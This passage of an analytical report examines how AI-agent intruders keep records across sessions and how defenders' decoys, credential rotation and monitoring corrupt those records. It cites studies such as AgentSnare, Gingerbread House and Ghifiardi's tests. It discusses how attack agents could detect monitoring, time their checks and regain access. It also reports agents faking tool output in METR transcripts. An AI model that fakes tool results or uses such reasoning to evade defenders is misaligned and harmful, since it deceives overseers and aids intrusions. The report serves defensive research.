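| Form of record | Plans, notes, stolen configurations, a knowledge base | Prompt logs, 2,597 reports, more than 400 scripts | A shared board with more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Visible errors | Plans that didn't fit the target | The published counts don't cover errors in the record | A false belief about scoring, wrong forecasts, damaged files, mistaken identity |
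| Who examined it | AWS and independent researchers | Gambit, with partial support from Oasis Security | METR and Redwood, with data from OpenAI |

The cases that lasted for weeks had the most human direction, and the only case without any lasted just days. None of the cases shows agents relying on their own records for weeks in a single network. The error counts in the table also depend on how closely people looked. METR may have found more mistakes only because it could compare messages with transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

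### Records as evidence against the attacker

Investigators can usually reconstruct a campaign from records that are good enough for a new session to resume it. The FortiGate actor stored plans, credentials and data on victims with its tools, which gave Amazon a comprehensive view of its methods. Amazon shared what it learned with partners so that they could warn or protect others. Once victims know which passwords an intruder has, they can change them all at once and make much of the intruder's record useless.

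Saved instructions are also revealing, because an agent needs a routine in text every time, while a human intruder may never write it down. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, identified three sets of such instructions, called skills, in another attacker's agent. One told the model how to use the attacker's own search script.

Independent researchers found cached prompts on the FortiGate server. These could be even more useful than notes for studying memory because they show what the model received. Investigators could compare them with the notes the agent saved to check whether a fact from one week reached the model in the next. No published analysis of the server reports such a check.

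A recovered record is the attacker's account of events and may be wrong. Models overstate their successes, as GTG-1002's operators found, so a note about a stolen database doesn't prove the theft. Logs can also be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had faked a tool's output. The cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, often because of restarts.

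Long transcripts are a problem for investigators as well as agents. Many ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read and summarise them, at a cost of about $400,000. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another's summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR's staff checked what they could, but expect that some errors remain.

Recovered files also come mostly from attackers who were careless with them. AWS rated the FortiGate actor's operational security as inadequate, and Gambit found the Mexican records in public view. A disciplined espionage group would be less likely to leave its notes on an open server, so investigators probably see records of the longest intrusions least often.

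## When the network changes or deceives the intruder

An agent can keep every note and still have a wrong record, because other people control the network it describes. Administrators reset passwords and replace machines for reasons unrelated to the intruder. Defenders who suspect an intrusion also make changes in response, and some plant false information for the intruder to find.

The table shows which kind of operational state each change invalidates, and whether an agent could notice the change without doing anything defenders might detect. The answers are judgements based on how such systems usually work, not measurements.

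| Change | What it spoils | Could an agent tell without a new, detectable observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | Credentials | Rarely, unless passwords expire on a known schedule |
| Expired token | Credentials, access held | Often, from the expiry time |
| Patch | Access held, notes on attempts | It can learn that a fix exists, but not that the victim installed it |
| Rebuilt machine | Access held, network map | Only if a backdoor there goes silent, which could also mean an outage |
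| New monitoring | Plans and rules | Almost never |
| Rotation of all credentials | Credentials, all at once | No |
| Eviction | Access held, credentials, plans | Perhaps, if every backdoor goes silent together |
| Decoy account or machine | Credentials, network map | No, because the entry looks like any other |

### Ordinary maintenance

Access tokens are the easiest credentials to track because many have an expiry time, which the agent can copy into its record. Passwords are harder to track because one may last for years or change the next day if its owner forgets it.

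A patch, an update that fixes a flaw, can close a way in. It can also make a record of a failed attempt out of date, since the new version may have a flaw the old one lacked.

When an administrator rebuilds a machine, it may keep its old name and address. Its entry on the agent's network map then still looks correct, although the backdoor and saved passwords are gone.

New monitoring is the hardest change to notice because it doesn't make any entry in the agent's notes false. The password still works and the server is still there, but an action that used to be safe now triggers an alarm. If the agent gets the same reply *o* whether or not anyone is watching, then P(o | watched) = P(o | unwatched), and by Bayes' rule its belief about whether it is being watched stays unchanged. The agent therefore learns nothing about the monitoring by looking again, and doing so gives the defenders another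 chance to detect the agent.

### Rotation and eviction

When defenders rotate credentials, they replace passwords and keys, often all of them within a short time. The half-life calculation then no longer applies, and an entry from yesterday is as useless as one from last month.

Suppose an agent returns after a month and puts the chance of a full password rotation at 10%. If there was no rotation, each old password has an 80% chance of still working. The probability of a rotation rises to 36% after one failed login, 74% after two and 93% after three. The agent would need about three failures to be fairly sure, and defenders who have just replaced every password have good reason to watch for anyone who tries the old ones.

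To evict an intruder, defenders remove the backdoors, close the original way in and replace the credentials. If they miss one backdoor, most of the intruder's map of the network is still useful. Even after a complete eviction, a well-kept record would help the intruder if it found a new way in, because the company would still have much the same servers and staff.

Defenders can also cut off one client and leave everything else unchanged. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this in a small lab on Google Cloud. An attacking client with a valid token logged in to a decoy service. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, the system refused the client's next request for data, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker's token was still valid, but the system no longer accepted it from that client. An agent that had recorded only "token valid"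 would have had no explanation for the refusal.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, three agents used a planted key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the system served them the key. They kept sending requests, and minutes later were still retrying the key, though it no longer worked.

### How decoys affect people

A decoy is a fake account, file or machine that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any use of it is a warning. Researchers studied how decoys affect human attackers before they studied the effect on AI attackers.

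In the Tularosa study, professional red-teamers, who attack networks with permission, spent two days on identical copies of a simulated network. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on agents that look for decoys, gives the number of participants as 130 and reports that those who had merely heard there might be deception made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) adds that participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

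Deception can also make true information less useful, because an intruder who knows that some entries may be fake has to doubt the real ones.

### How decoys affect agents

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed decoys aimed at language-model attackers. They planted fake notices, weaknesses and credentials in 17 kinds of places where penetration testers often look, such as configuration files and web pages. They tested the decoys against PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 70B. The decoys worked as intended in 55% to 68% of cases on average, depending on the model.

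Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put ten planted items on each of 11 practice machines and attacked them with PentestGPT and GPT-4o. The agent solved all the easy machines and some of the medium ones without the items, but in all 33 runs with them, it failed to find even the first way in.

These models are old now, and newer ones are harder to fool with fixed decoys. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a newer version of PentestGPT against 15 web applications, using four models in turn: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3. Each model had three attempts per application. Without any defence, the agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. They still succeeded in 29 when the applications were defended with 13 planted items, many of the kinds that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used. The agents ignored six of the items because they didn't fit what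 the agents were investigating, and dropped another five after one or two checks.

AgentSnare itself did much better. It builds a fake computer system around the attacker during the attack and keeps a list of everything it has invented, so the attacker sees the same thing if it looks again. No agent compromised a real target, and 648 of the agents' 724 claims of success (89.5%) were based on evidence from the fake system.

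Another adaptive system, AgentTrap, had a much smaller effect. It places decoys next to the real target and changes its replies as the attack develops. *AgentTrap* (2026) reports that in tests with eight agents on one web application, the success rate against the real target fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. The AgentSnare tests used different targets and agents, so the two results don't show which design is better.

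Some of the protection credited to decoys may come from ordinary repairs. Ghifiardi tested a repair with and without a decoy in 60 sessions with a small model, Qwen3.5 4B. When a web service leaked a real key, the agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the agent never stole them, with or without a decoy key in place of the real one. The decoy did identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial with a 9.7-billion-parameter model, the agent ignored decoys placed beside a real leak and used the leak.

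### True notes about a fake system

The defence tested in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how an accurate note can mislead. A model read a web application's source code and planned decoys for it. Once a client touched a decoy or attacked a spot the model had predicted, a router sent all the client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

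| Attacker and tasks | Real targets compromised without the defence | With the planned decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX, the attack framework that the FBI warned about, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In about half of its runs against the defence, its attack worked only on the copy. If an agent had noted "attack succeeded, files readable", the note would have been true of the copy but not of the company's server. The newer PentestGPT requires every observation to match real tool output, but that rule wouldn't catch this error because the output was real.

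The copy also contained a fake secret, as did some of the decoys. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working attack. In five reports it called one item a decoy and presented another planted secret as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers differed in their software and instructions as well as in their models, so the models may not be the only reason for the different results. Opus 4.8's instructions, for example, included noting any decoys it saw.

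### How long a false fact lasts

In the ARTEX runs, some false facts lasted until the final report, but each run was limited to 25 minutes. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues examined the agent's record more directly. They counted misinformation as successful once it entered the agent's summary of what it knew, and observed that the agent then considered it in all later steps. They don't report how many steps followed or how often the false fact changed a decision.

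Planted entries can also do harm when the agent doesn't believe them. In a separate test, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put one obviously valuable task on PentestGPT's task list and then added worthless ones. After about 60 additions, or 10,000 tokens, the agent chose the valuable task in around 20% of cases, down from 100%, even though it was still on the list.

ARTEX accidentally came closest to a test across sessions. Roh and colleagues ran all the tasks on one installation, whose database of targets carried over between tasks. In 147 of 176 runs, the agent received records from other tasks, and in 22 of those runs the records came from an earlier run against the same flaw. Those records could have included fake credentials from that earlier run. Roh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the old records helped or misled the agent.

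None of these experiments measured how often a false fact from one session changed what an agent did in a later one. Each of Ghifiardi's 60 sessions began with a new conversation. The longest-lasting example is the false belief about the scorer in the Hugging Face attack, which nobody planted. Researchers could run ARTEX twice on the same tasks, once keeping its database and once wiping it, and count the planted facts that reappear.

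### What it costs to check again

Agents can date their entries and check the old ones, which helps when the network changes gradually. Dates don't help with decoys, because a fake password was already fake when the agent recorded it.

Checking takes time even when no defender is watching. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) found that, for agents searching open-source code for flaws, verifying one idea cost 11.1 times as much as forming it, and verification took up 73.8% of the agents' time. Credentials are usually quicker to test than flaws, so this is only a loose comparison. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added misleading clues to hacking challenges that agents could already solve. Agents that still found the answer typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens.

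In a live network, checks also create activity that defenders can detect, which matters most to intruders who wait a long time between visits. Suppose that each entry has a 2% chance per day of becoming false, and that an agent needs five entries for its next step. The chance that all five are still true is 90% one day after the agent's last visit, but only 5% after 30 days. An agent that returns daily can therefore usually skip the checks, while one that returns monthly almost always has something to correct.

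Five extra checks would barely make an agent that runs 300 commands a day more noticeable, since they add less than 2% to its activity. A patient intruder might visit once a month to take a single action, and five checks would raise that to six. Its total risk may still be low, because it would make only 20 checks in four visits. But it stays hidden by doing very little, and the checks would remove much of that advantage.

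Decoys make checking even riskier, because a successful login can set off an alarm. Suppose a record lists 40 credentials, of which nine work, two are decoys that accept a login and the rest have expired. An agent that tries them in random order until a login succeeds has an 18% chance of reaching a decoy first. If it tests the whole list, it will use both decoys.

General suspicion can protect an agent from planted items, but it also makes the agent reject harmless material. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues warned GPT-4o about their methods and told it to avoid them, the success rate of the planted items fell from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of the harmless material. A combination of several detectors rejected only 25% of the harmless material but let 14% of the planted items succeed. At that rate, an agent that met ten planted items would have a 78% chance of falling for at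 least one.

Roh and colleagues cite *Rouxii* as evidence that prompting can make agents good at spotting decoy systems. But when Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the Rouxii agent against AgentSnare, using GPT-5.4, 78% of its claims of success were still based on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for an agent that wasn't looking for deception. The Rouxii agent compromised none of the 15 real targets, compared with three when there was no defence. An agent can check a fact repeatedly and still be wrong if the defender controls every answer.

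### What defenders can do, and how fast intruders can respond

Ghifiardi's comparison suggests that defenders gain most from fixing real weaknesses. Decoys then provide a warning if they are placed where an intruder has to look and still seem real on closer inspection. Decoys that rely on hidden instructions to the agent may stop working, because, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out, developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such instructions.

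Login attempts with old credentials can also warn defenders. People often type their previous password just after changing it, but someone who tries several outdated passwords months later is probably working from an old list.

Decoys can also fool a company's own AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one and lost its access. A temporary block, like the 15-minute one in that test, limits the damage from such mistakes. The router that Roh and colleagues built never moves a client back to the real application, so a legitimate user it mistook for an attacker would keep using a fake one.

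Frequent changes are less effective against an intruder that replaces lost access quickly. GTG-20006 already renewed tokens on a schedule. Roh and colleagues cite reports by Google and Microsoft of real ARTEX intrusions that gained privileged access within hours. Suppose each of an intruder's logins lasts 10 days on average, and the intruder still has another way in when one stops working. A human team that needs two days to get a new login would be without one 17% of the time, while an agent that needs one hour would be without one 0.4% of the time.

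This speed helps only an intruder that notices the loss, and an agent that visits once a month may not notice for weeks. Each renewal is also another action that defenders can detect. But if defenders replace passwords one department at a time over a week and leave one backdoor in place, a fast agent may collect new passwords as quickly as it loses the old ones.
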